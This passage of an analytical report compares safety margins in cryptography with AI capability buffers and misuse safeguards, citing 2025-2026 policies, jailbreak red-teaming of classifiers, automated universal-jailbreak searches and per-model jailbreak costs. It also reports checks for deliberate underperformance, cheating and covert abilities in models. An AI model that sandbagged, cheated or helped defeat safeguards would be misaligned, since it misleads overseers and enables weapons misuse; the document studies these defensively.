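| Rounds | Work needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 90,000 operations |
| 6 | 2⁴⁴ operations |
| 7 | 2⁹⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁰ bytes of storage |
| 10 (full cipher) | 2¹²⁶ operations, but slower in practice than trying every key |

Going from six rounds to seven increases the user's work by a sixth and multiplies the attacker's by 2⁵⁵. The seven-round attack would need over 200 million times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016, based on Aumasson's figure for those shipments. Cryptographers can therefore break six rounds in practice and seven in theory, which leaves AES a margin of four rounds against practical attacks, or three if theoretical attacks count.

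Aumasson argues that many ciphers have more rounds than they need. Designers sensibly start with a high number, because a new cipher may have undiscovered flaws and an early break would eliminate it from a competition. But nobody lowers the number once the cipher becomes a standard, however little progress attackers make. The designers of SHA-3, a standard hash function, increased its rounds from 18 to 24 because of an attack that would have taken 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, according to *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025). Aumasson proposed 10 rounds for SHA-3, 9 for AES-128, and 8 instead of 20 for ChaCha, a cipher common on the web.

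Cryptographers call a 256-bit cipher broken if someone finds an attack that takes 2²³⁴ steps, although nobody could ever carry out that many. Aumasson thinks most attacks on shortened ciphers are good news for the designers, because they show that experts tried hard and still failed to break the full version. Attackers get into real systems through software bugs and badly kept keys, which extra rounds do not fix.

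The opposite view predates the paper. In 2009 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that if you can break n rounds of a cipher, you should design it with 2n or 3n. This is a factor of safety of 2 or 3, similar to those Victorian engineers used, and on that basis Schneier recommended 16 rounds for AES-128. Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, pointed to DES and several other systems that had been broken and asked whether cryptographers had not learned "to stop cutting things so close" (Bernstein (2018)). In 2025 nobody had attacked eight rounds of ChaCha, but Bernstein (2025) still recommended 20 unless a user needs the speed of 12 or 8.

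None of the shortened ciphers Aumasson proposed has been broken so far. But between the 2019 paper and the 2025 review, the best attack on seven-round ChaCha went from 2²³⁸ steps to 2¹⁴⁸, a 2⁹⁰-fold reduction that came entirely from better methods. The attack is still impractical, partly because it needs 2¹²⁶ blocks of data, but the eight-round version has only one more round.

*Too Much Crypto explained*, which an AI model drafted and Aumasson edited, compares needless rounds to building every highway bridge to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers. The comparison captures the waste, but a bridge doesn't face attackers who spend twenty years looking for a better way to overload it. Whether the extra rounds are worth having depends mostly on how much they slow the cipher. Cutting AES from 10 rounds to 9 saves so little time that Aumasson now sees no meaningful gain in it, so the tenth round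 is worth keeping. ChaCha runs 2.5 times faster with 8 rounds, which may justify a thinner margin where speed matters.

### SIKE: a shortcut that ignored the key length

AES uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key systems let strangers communicate securely, but they need a mathematical problem that only the key's owner can solve. Such a problem must have structure, which an attacker may also be able to exploit.

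SIKE was a candidate in the competition that NIST, which sets American encryption standards, ran to find public-key systems that would resist quantum computers. Its secret was a path between two elliptic curves, and the fastest known way to find the path took exponentially longer as the key grew. In July 2022 SIKE advanced to the fourth round. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. For two people to agree on a key, each also had to publish where their secret path sent certain points. The attack combined this information with a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret.

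The designers meant the smallest version to be about as hard to break as AES-128 and the largest about as hard as AES-256, so the largest should have taken about 2¹²⁸ times as much work. Castryck and Decru broke the largest in under 21 hours, only about 20 times as long as the smallest took. Breaking a key several times longer would have taken only days or weeks, because the attack's running time no longer rose steeply with key length.

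### Falling estimates for RSA

RSA, an older public-key system still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would let a quantum computer do this quickly. Since then, RSA's security against this attack has depended on how large a quantum computer the method needs and whether anyone can build one.

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption keys have fallen fast. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to under a million qubits and less than a week, without assuming better hardware. Early in 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum put the figure below 100,000 qubits, although its design assumes a type of error correction that is harder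 to build. Better theoretical methods produced this 200-fold drop in about seven years. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* also describes updated estimates for elliptic-curve keys, the other common kind, and mentions Google's 2029 timeline for its own move to quantum-resistant systems.

A longer RSA key would not help much against Shor's attack. With the usual methods, doubling the key's length multiplies the work of both the attack and the user's own decryption by roughly eight, so the defender gains no advantage.

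A quantum computer that could make RSA useless would only reduce AES's margin, which users could restore with a longer key. Such a computer could in principle search 2¹²⁸ keys in about 2⁶⁴ steps, though Aumasson notes that the search would actually take much more work than this suggests. A 256-bit key brings the number of steps back to 2¹²⁸ and adds 40% to the user's work.

### What AI found in 2026

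Several results in 2026 tested these margins in a new way, with attacks found by AI models. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered, each for about $100,000 of computing.

One was against HAWK, a candidate digital signature system that had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours to find a hidden symmetry in the mathematical object HAWK relies on. Anthropic says this halved the effective key size. For HAWK-512, the attack lowers the estimated security from the intended 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to 81 (Aumasson, 2026, *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*). Nobody can carry out 2¹⁰⁸ steps, so the key was still safe in practice. Unlike SIKE, HAWK could have recovered its margin by using longer keys, but short keys were much of its appeal, and the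 designers withdrew it.

The other attack was on AES reduced to seven of its ten rounds, which leaves a margin of three rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, a gain of 8 to 10 bits, but it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, says this won't happen.

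Aumasson thinks the model's failure to find any attack on the full cipher may matter more than what it did find. That failure is some evidence that AES is secure, but it is weaker than it looks because the model at first searched very little, on the assumption that better attacks on AES were impossible. It found the new attack only after a researcher had prompted it several times to look for something original.

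The largest improvement was on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices that fewer people had studied. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic's model found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The margin in rounds is still 24 against 13, but attacking those 13 rounds has gone from infeasible to easy. The best known attack depends on how hard people have looked, so a cipher that few have studied can seem to have a larger margin than it does.

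In November, Anthropic published a result that affects ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main standards NIST has chosen to replace RSA and similar systems. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and use ones with a repeating structure that keeps the keys short. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. A panel of 21 cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the sizes in use, the attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need, and those are already infeasible.

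The new algorithm makes the attacker's work grow more slowly as n increases. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2²⁵⁶. The new algorithm belongs to a class whose cost grows more like n^(log n). Leaving out the constants, which are enormous in this case, the same doubling takes the work from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, a factor of only 2¹⁷. The two standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security by adding more components of that size, so the smaller gain from doubling n does not apply to them directly. CIRG expects improvements to the attack and leaves open whether they will make it practical.

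A similar gap between theory and practice appeared in October, when OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain basic logic problems take exponentially long to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The work no longer grows exponentially in the limit, but an attacker gains nothing at any usable input size.

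AI also found attacks that avoid the hard problem. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to search published schemes and found eight that fail at their stated settings or claims. In each case, the flaw was one level above the mathematical assumption meant to make the scheme secure. One was a commitment, which should work like a sealed envelope, but its owner could open it to reveal any message. A larger key would not have fixed this. The Chinese company MiniMax also found attacks on experimental schemes, using an internal model (TechNode, *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code*, 2026).

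### What longer keys cannot cover

CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support, which is a larger margin of the usual kind. In case someone finds a shortcut, it also encourages systems that let users replace a broken scheme quickly, and hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid is much like an alternate load path, because it helps no matter why one scheme fails. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that NIST has already picked a backup, HQC, that does not rely on lattices. NIST (2026) is still confident in its current standards, but wants organizations to adopt them faster and cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

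### Three conditions

Key length gives reliable protection if the attacker's resources are bounded, the work needed for an attack rises steeply with key length, and the attacker has no easier way in. The first condition is easy to meet, because a 128-bit key would resist an exhaustive search using all the computers in the world. Exhaustive search meets the second, because each added bit doubles the number of possible keys.

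Cryptographers have seldom proved that a cipher has no attack faster than trying every key. One exception is the one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it. An attacker without the key can't rule out any message of that length, so no amount of computing helps, but few people can exchange that much key in advance. Aumasson accepts that nobody can prove that attacks on ciphers like AES won't get substantially better. People trust these ciphers because years of public attempts to break them have failed.

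The strength of that evidence depends on who tried and how hard. Cryptographers have attacked AES since 1998 and have found no practical attack on more than six rounds. SIKE was broken in an hour, eleven years after the idea behind it became public, but far fewer people had worked on it. With AI, such searches take much less effort, so a cipher that survives them could gain in months the kind of record that AES built over decades. But outsiders can count a failed attack only if they hear about it, so CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

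## AI capability thresholds: how far below the danger level is a model?

A cipher's designer can calculate how many keys an attacker would have to try. AI developers also claim a safety margin, but they have to estimate it by testing their models. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If tests show that a model is far enough below the threshold, the developer may release it with ordinary safeguards. In structural engineering terms, the model's ability is the load, and the threshold is the most that ordinary safeguards can bear.

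In principle this margin is very good against an attacker, because a model that cannot design a weapon will not produce a design however cleverly it is asked. But it is hard to find out what the model can do and how close that is to the threshold.

### A buffer of six

The AI company Anthropic quantified this margin in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It measured the margin in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. For example, three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements made after training.

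The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer between the test result that triggers action and the threshold. A model passed only if a model with six times its effective compute would still be below the threshold. Without the buffer, a model could pass just under the threshold and its successor could cross it before the next test. A successor with four times the effective compute of a model that passed with the buffer would still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

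The sixfold buffer was larger than the factors of safety used for buildings, but a model's ability grows much more slowly than its effective compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale. On that scale, ability rises by about 0.168 × ln(g) when effective compute grows by a factor of g, so a sixfold increase adds 0.30 units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so the buffer was less than a third of the distance between them.

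Better algorithms use up the buffer even if a developer buys no more chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a sixfold buffer lasts ln 6 / ln g years, or one year at the central estimate. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no gain to 50-fold, and a second method, based on the most efficient models instead of the most capable, gives about ninefold.

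| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time a sixfold buffer lasts | Gain in three months | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 12 months | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 50-fold | 5.5 months | 2.7-fold | 7.1-fold |

Developers have kept adding computation. In the same data, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and at that pace a margin of 0.30 units lasts six to seven months.

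### From a number to an argument

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test well. At the top of Ho and colleagues' range, a sixfold buffer would have run out in less than six months. But Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the same revision because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer a model needed.

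In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic also reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. From then on, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold and informally estimate how further progress would change that distance.

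The arguments became harder to make as models improved. When Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

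Likewise, Anthropic concluded that month that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for AI research. But it added that confidently ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 2026, still lists thresholds but has no numerical buffer. It recommends that developers whose models have crossed a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

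The threshold for AI research keeps moving. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold, and a sixfold buffer would then last under five months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a heavily redacted November study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That would not necessarily cross the threshold, because under the July wording a speed-up from AI does not count if other things have slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult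 to operationalize". Both the model's capability and the threshold are therefore uncertain, as if an engineer were unsure of both the load on a beam and the beam's strength.

### Buffers without numbers

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each critical level of ability, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Anthropic's sixfold buffer had the same purpose, but Google does not state the size of its margin. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

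When a model sets off the alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level, it may update the alert threshold to keep the buffer appropriate. That is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious. But without a published buffer size, outsiders cannot tell whether Google has corrected a false alarm or given up part of its margin.

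The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for gains in ability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number. Developers must explain their margins to the regulator, the EU's AI Office, which could then compare them.

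The code is more specific about theft. It describes outside thieves as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This is a design-basis threat like the one for nuclear plants, except that the numbers are public. For testing, the code requires developers only to match the skill of the relevant "misuse actors" at drawing out a model's abilities. A similar description of the misuse actors' time, budget and tools would give testers a definite standard to meet.

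### Errors that average out and errors that people exploit

Some testing errors resemble the scatter in the strength of concrete. A model gets lucky on a few questions, or the testers misjudge how hard a task is. These errors make some models look more capable than they are and others less. A longer test reduces these errors, and an ordinary margin handles them well.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools or further training. Its errors mostly underestimate the model, because a tester who misses the best method records a score that is too low. Outsiders who want the dangerous ability will keep looking, and they need only the method that works best. Suppose the results of different methods follow a normal distribution, and the developer tries 10 methods while outsiders try 10,000. The best of 10 is typically about 1.5 standard deviations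 above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The developer has then underestimated the model by about 2.3 standard deviations, and repeating the same 10 tests will not reveal the error. An attacker gains the same advantage by inspecting many columns. Real methods are not independent, so the gap may be smaller, but outsiders also have months or years after release to look for better ones.

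Anthropic's model found the attack on seven-round AES only after repeated prompting. A tester who gave up after the first attempt would have concluded that the model could not do it.

None of the three policies quantifies the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the capability the developer's tests bring out and what a determined outsider could bring out. If better elicitation adds as much capability as a sixfold rise in effective compute, it uses up a sixfold buffer as soon as the model is released. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the elicitation effort at 1% of compute, while the 2024 revision instead required matching the efforts of likely adversaries.

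Google warns that outsiders may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk, so its tests need to be conservative. It makes a reasonable exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to work harder than Google itself at using AI to speed up that research. It can therefore partly judge this ability from its own progress. A company has no comparable experience of using its models to make weapons.

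A model might also underperform deliberately. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Reviewing the written reasoning works only while it reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and notice tests more often, than the company believes. Underperforming convincingly takes skill, so the resulting error could be largest for the most capable models, where the margin matters most.

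### Models that have outgrown the tests

Even without any opponent, the strongest models have become hard to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. That month's leading model already had a longer time horizon than this. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks.

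That uncertainty is larger than the old buffer. In Ho and colleagues' data, a 0.30-unit increase in ability corresponds to a time horizon about three times as long. Suppose a developer had set a threshold at 36 hours and measured a model at 12, roughly a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If the error is normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval's upper end of 66 hours implies a standard deviation of ln(66/12) / 1.96 ≈ 0.87. The margin between the measurement and the threshold is ln(36/12) ≈ 1.1, so the reliability index is about 1.1 / 0.87 ≈ 1.3, and the model has about a 1 in 10 chance of already being over the threshold. American building codes aim for an index of 3. This calculation covers only measurement error, and does not allow for outsiders eliciting better performance from the model.

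METR has since added much longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still found that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that models did much worse on the update's tasks that need judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Automating AI research would take judgement as well as the ability to do tasks that a computer can check, so a long time horizon on the checkable tasks may overstate how close a model is to that threshold.

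Longer tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If time horizons double every four months, they grow from 12 hours to 32 in less than six months.

A deeper objection is that the scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps the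 way a thermometer does. If so, a model "three times below the threshold" can be far from it on one part of the scale and very close to it on another.

The trend is more certain than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would take up most of a threefold gap between a model and the danger level.

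### An alarm or a measured distance

The best argument for buffers is that an alarm only has to go off early enough, which doesn't require measuring accurately how far a model is below the danger level. False alarms are acceptable if responding to them takes little money or effort. Anthropic's experience supports this. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards for biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, without having established that its model had crossed the threshold, and it says the cost to the company was reasonable.

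An alarm can also track the pace of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. A sixfold buffer that normally lasts a year would last six months at double the pace, leaving three or four months to respond after detection. The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, a rate that is tolerable if an alarm only prompts more tests but too high if it stops work.

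The objection is that nobody can know whether an alarm will go off in time without some idea of how far the model is from the danger level. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that dangerous abilities will change suddenly with scale, in which case a buffer based on smooth progress would give little warning. Ambiguous results also persuade few people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince other developers and governments to act, but found that its uncertainty made the case weak.

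If a buffer serves as an alarm, it should last longer than the developer needs to prepare stronger safeguards, just as a safe should resist burglars for longer than the police take to arrive. A developer that needs six months and has a buffer that lasts 12 has a factor of safety of 2. If algorithms improve 50-fold a year, the buffer runs out sooner and the factor is 0.9. Both times are uncertain, but a developer can estimate them from its own record. It needs to know much more to justify releasing a model with only ordinary safeguards because the model is "far enough" below a threshold. It then has to know how far below the threshold the model is and how much of that distance outsiders could make up through better elicitation.

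Developers have recently proposed controlling the pace of AI development directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's loss figures in reply. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures to cover its drawbacks. Loss does not reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities.

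*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes stopping development altogether. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. A pause in release can do this without anyone having to measure how far a model is from a threshold, but it does not limit the risk from stronger models that a company trains and uses internally.

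## AI misuse safeguards: do they hold when someone searches for the gap?

When a developer can no longer show that its model is too weak to be dangerous, the developer has to keep people from using the model's dangerous abilities. The load is then the effort an attacker is willing to put into getting around the safeguards, and the resistance is the effort it takes to succeed.

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with most of them. Because a novice also cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, a single lucky answer is of little use, but a jailbreak that works reliably could help with the whole process.

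### Refusals, filters and bans

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This stops casual misuse, but skilled people routinely get around it. Some developers therefore add classifiers, separate AI models that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

A developer can also act against the person trying to misuse the model. If an account keeps setting off the classifiers, the developer can suspend it, ban it or report its owner to the police, and identity checks make it harder to open another. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might combine these measures. This developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates the model and its classifiers every day to block new jailbreaks.

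Bans penalize users for failed attempts to get past the safeguards. Without a penalty, an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works.

### Success rate and effort

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a fixed test set that get a harmful answer. In early 2025 Anthropic tried 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts on its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% succeeded against refusal training alone, compared with 4.4% when classifiers were added.

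The result depends heavily on who chose the attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that announcement, also reports a second test set, on which refusal training alone let only 14% of attempts through. For the first set, the researchers had kept only prompts that worked against a model with no safeguards. The second set came from human testers, who had often changed their questions so much that a model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. Refusal training therefore blocked very little in either set, even though the share of attempts that got through was six times higher in the first.

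A low success rate also doesn't stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 90%. Real attempts are not independent, but this often helps the attacker, who can learn from each failure and reuse whatever works.

The better measure of a safeguard against an adaptive attacker is the time, money or number of attempts that a skilled and motivated person needs to find a universal jailbreak. Testers rate safes in much the same way.

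### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025

Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a written list of rules about which content is allowed. The rules might permit questions about school chemistry but forbid questions about purifying a restricted chemical. An AI model uses the rules to write many examples of harmless and harmful exchanges. The developers then translate and rephrase the examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the request, and another scores the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

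Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

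One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak relied on a software error, which let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged the answer. Many of the other high-scoring reports exploited the grading system, for instance with very long answers, instead of defeating the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers tend to target the weakest component. A real attacker could use the software error but would gain nothing from fooling the grader.

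Even the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues use this to illustrate how partial protection could add up. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who can retry the difficult steps or combine several jailbreaks would do much better.

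Anthropic then built a more practical version, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Automated tests found no single method that got answers to all ten test questions. But in February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one with a universal jailbreak.

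Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the weaknesses.

### The 2026 successor

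In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked their own version of the earlier design. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities, meaning methods that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. The main weakness was that the output classifier checked the answer without the question, and some answers look harmless out of context.

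The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the question. This took 50% more computing, so they added a first stage that needs little computing. This stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while it writes. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the full classifier. It can flag exchanges on weak evidence because they then get a second check instead of a refusal.

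The main tests of the two generations compare as follows. The refusal figures cover ordinary traffic, nearly all of which is harmless.

| Test | Participants | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Requests refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 183 active | About 4,700 | 0 | About 44% | High, no figure given |
| 2025 updated version, automated test | None (10,000 prompts) | – | 0 | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
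| 2025 public demo | 339 | About 3,700 | 1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2026 successor | Not reported | 1,736 | 0 | 0.05% | 3.5% of what the earlier design needed |

If the earlier design added about 23.7% to computation, the new one adds less than 1%. The reductions in computation and refusals are impressive, and better established than the improvement in security. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious vulnerability. At the old system's rate of 13 in 695,000, they would have expected 3.7, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence, because at the old rate of four in 695,000, testers would have had about a one in three chance of finding none. These comparisons are also rough, because the tests used different questions and rewards.

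Whether a safeguard holds also depends on who searches for the gap, as it does with ciphers. The team tested a version between the two designs, and no participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got every question answered in full detail. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on advanced science questions and found that two jailbreaks lowered its score from 74% to 32% and 49%. This gives the defender some extra margin, but the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce performance less.

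### Harder to beat, and still beatable

Safeguards now take much more effort to get around, but determined attackers still succeed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) adds that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, and that the institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

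The improvement is also uneven within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had put their effort into the narrow category that worried them most. The talk attributes the progress to this effort and not to more capable models, so there is no reason to expect safeguards to improve by themselves.

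*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated search has since produced universal jailbreaks against the strongest deployed classifiers. However, the search triggered so many flags that the developers would probably have banned an ordinary account.

The value of those flags depends on how quickly the developer acts on them. Suppose that finding a serious vulnerability takes 198,000 attempts and that the classifiers flag half of them. If the developer bans an account after 20 flags, each account lasts about 40 attempts, and the attacker needs about 5,000 accounts. If the ban comes only after 2,000 flags, 50 accounts are enough. Stricter bans therefore make the attack far more difficult, even with the same classifier. They also hit innocent users such as chemists, whose ordinary questions are more likely to set off the classifiers.

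An attacker who fails against one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. A universal jailbreak is defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

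These prices assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The differences between models matter even for a novice. If all four could give equally useful help, the protection against someone willing to try each of them would be worth $58, however much the makers of the other three had spent. Attackers would move to the weakest model, just as they moved to other targets after embassies were fortified. A strong safeguard still reduces the harm if its model is much more capable than the alternatives, because the attacker then has to settle for worse help.

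### Models that anyone can download

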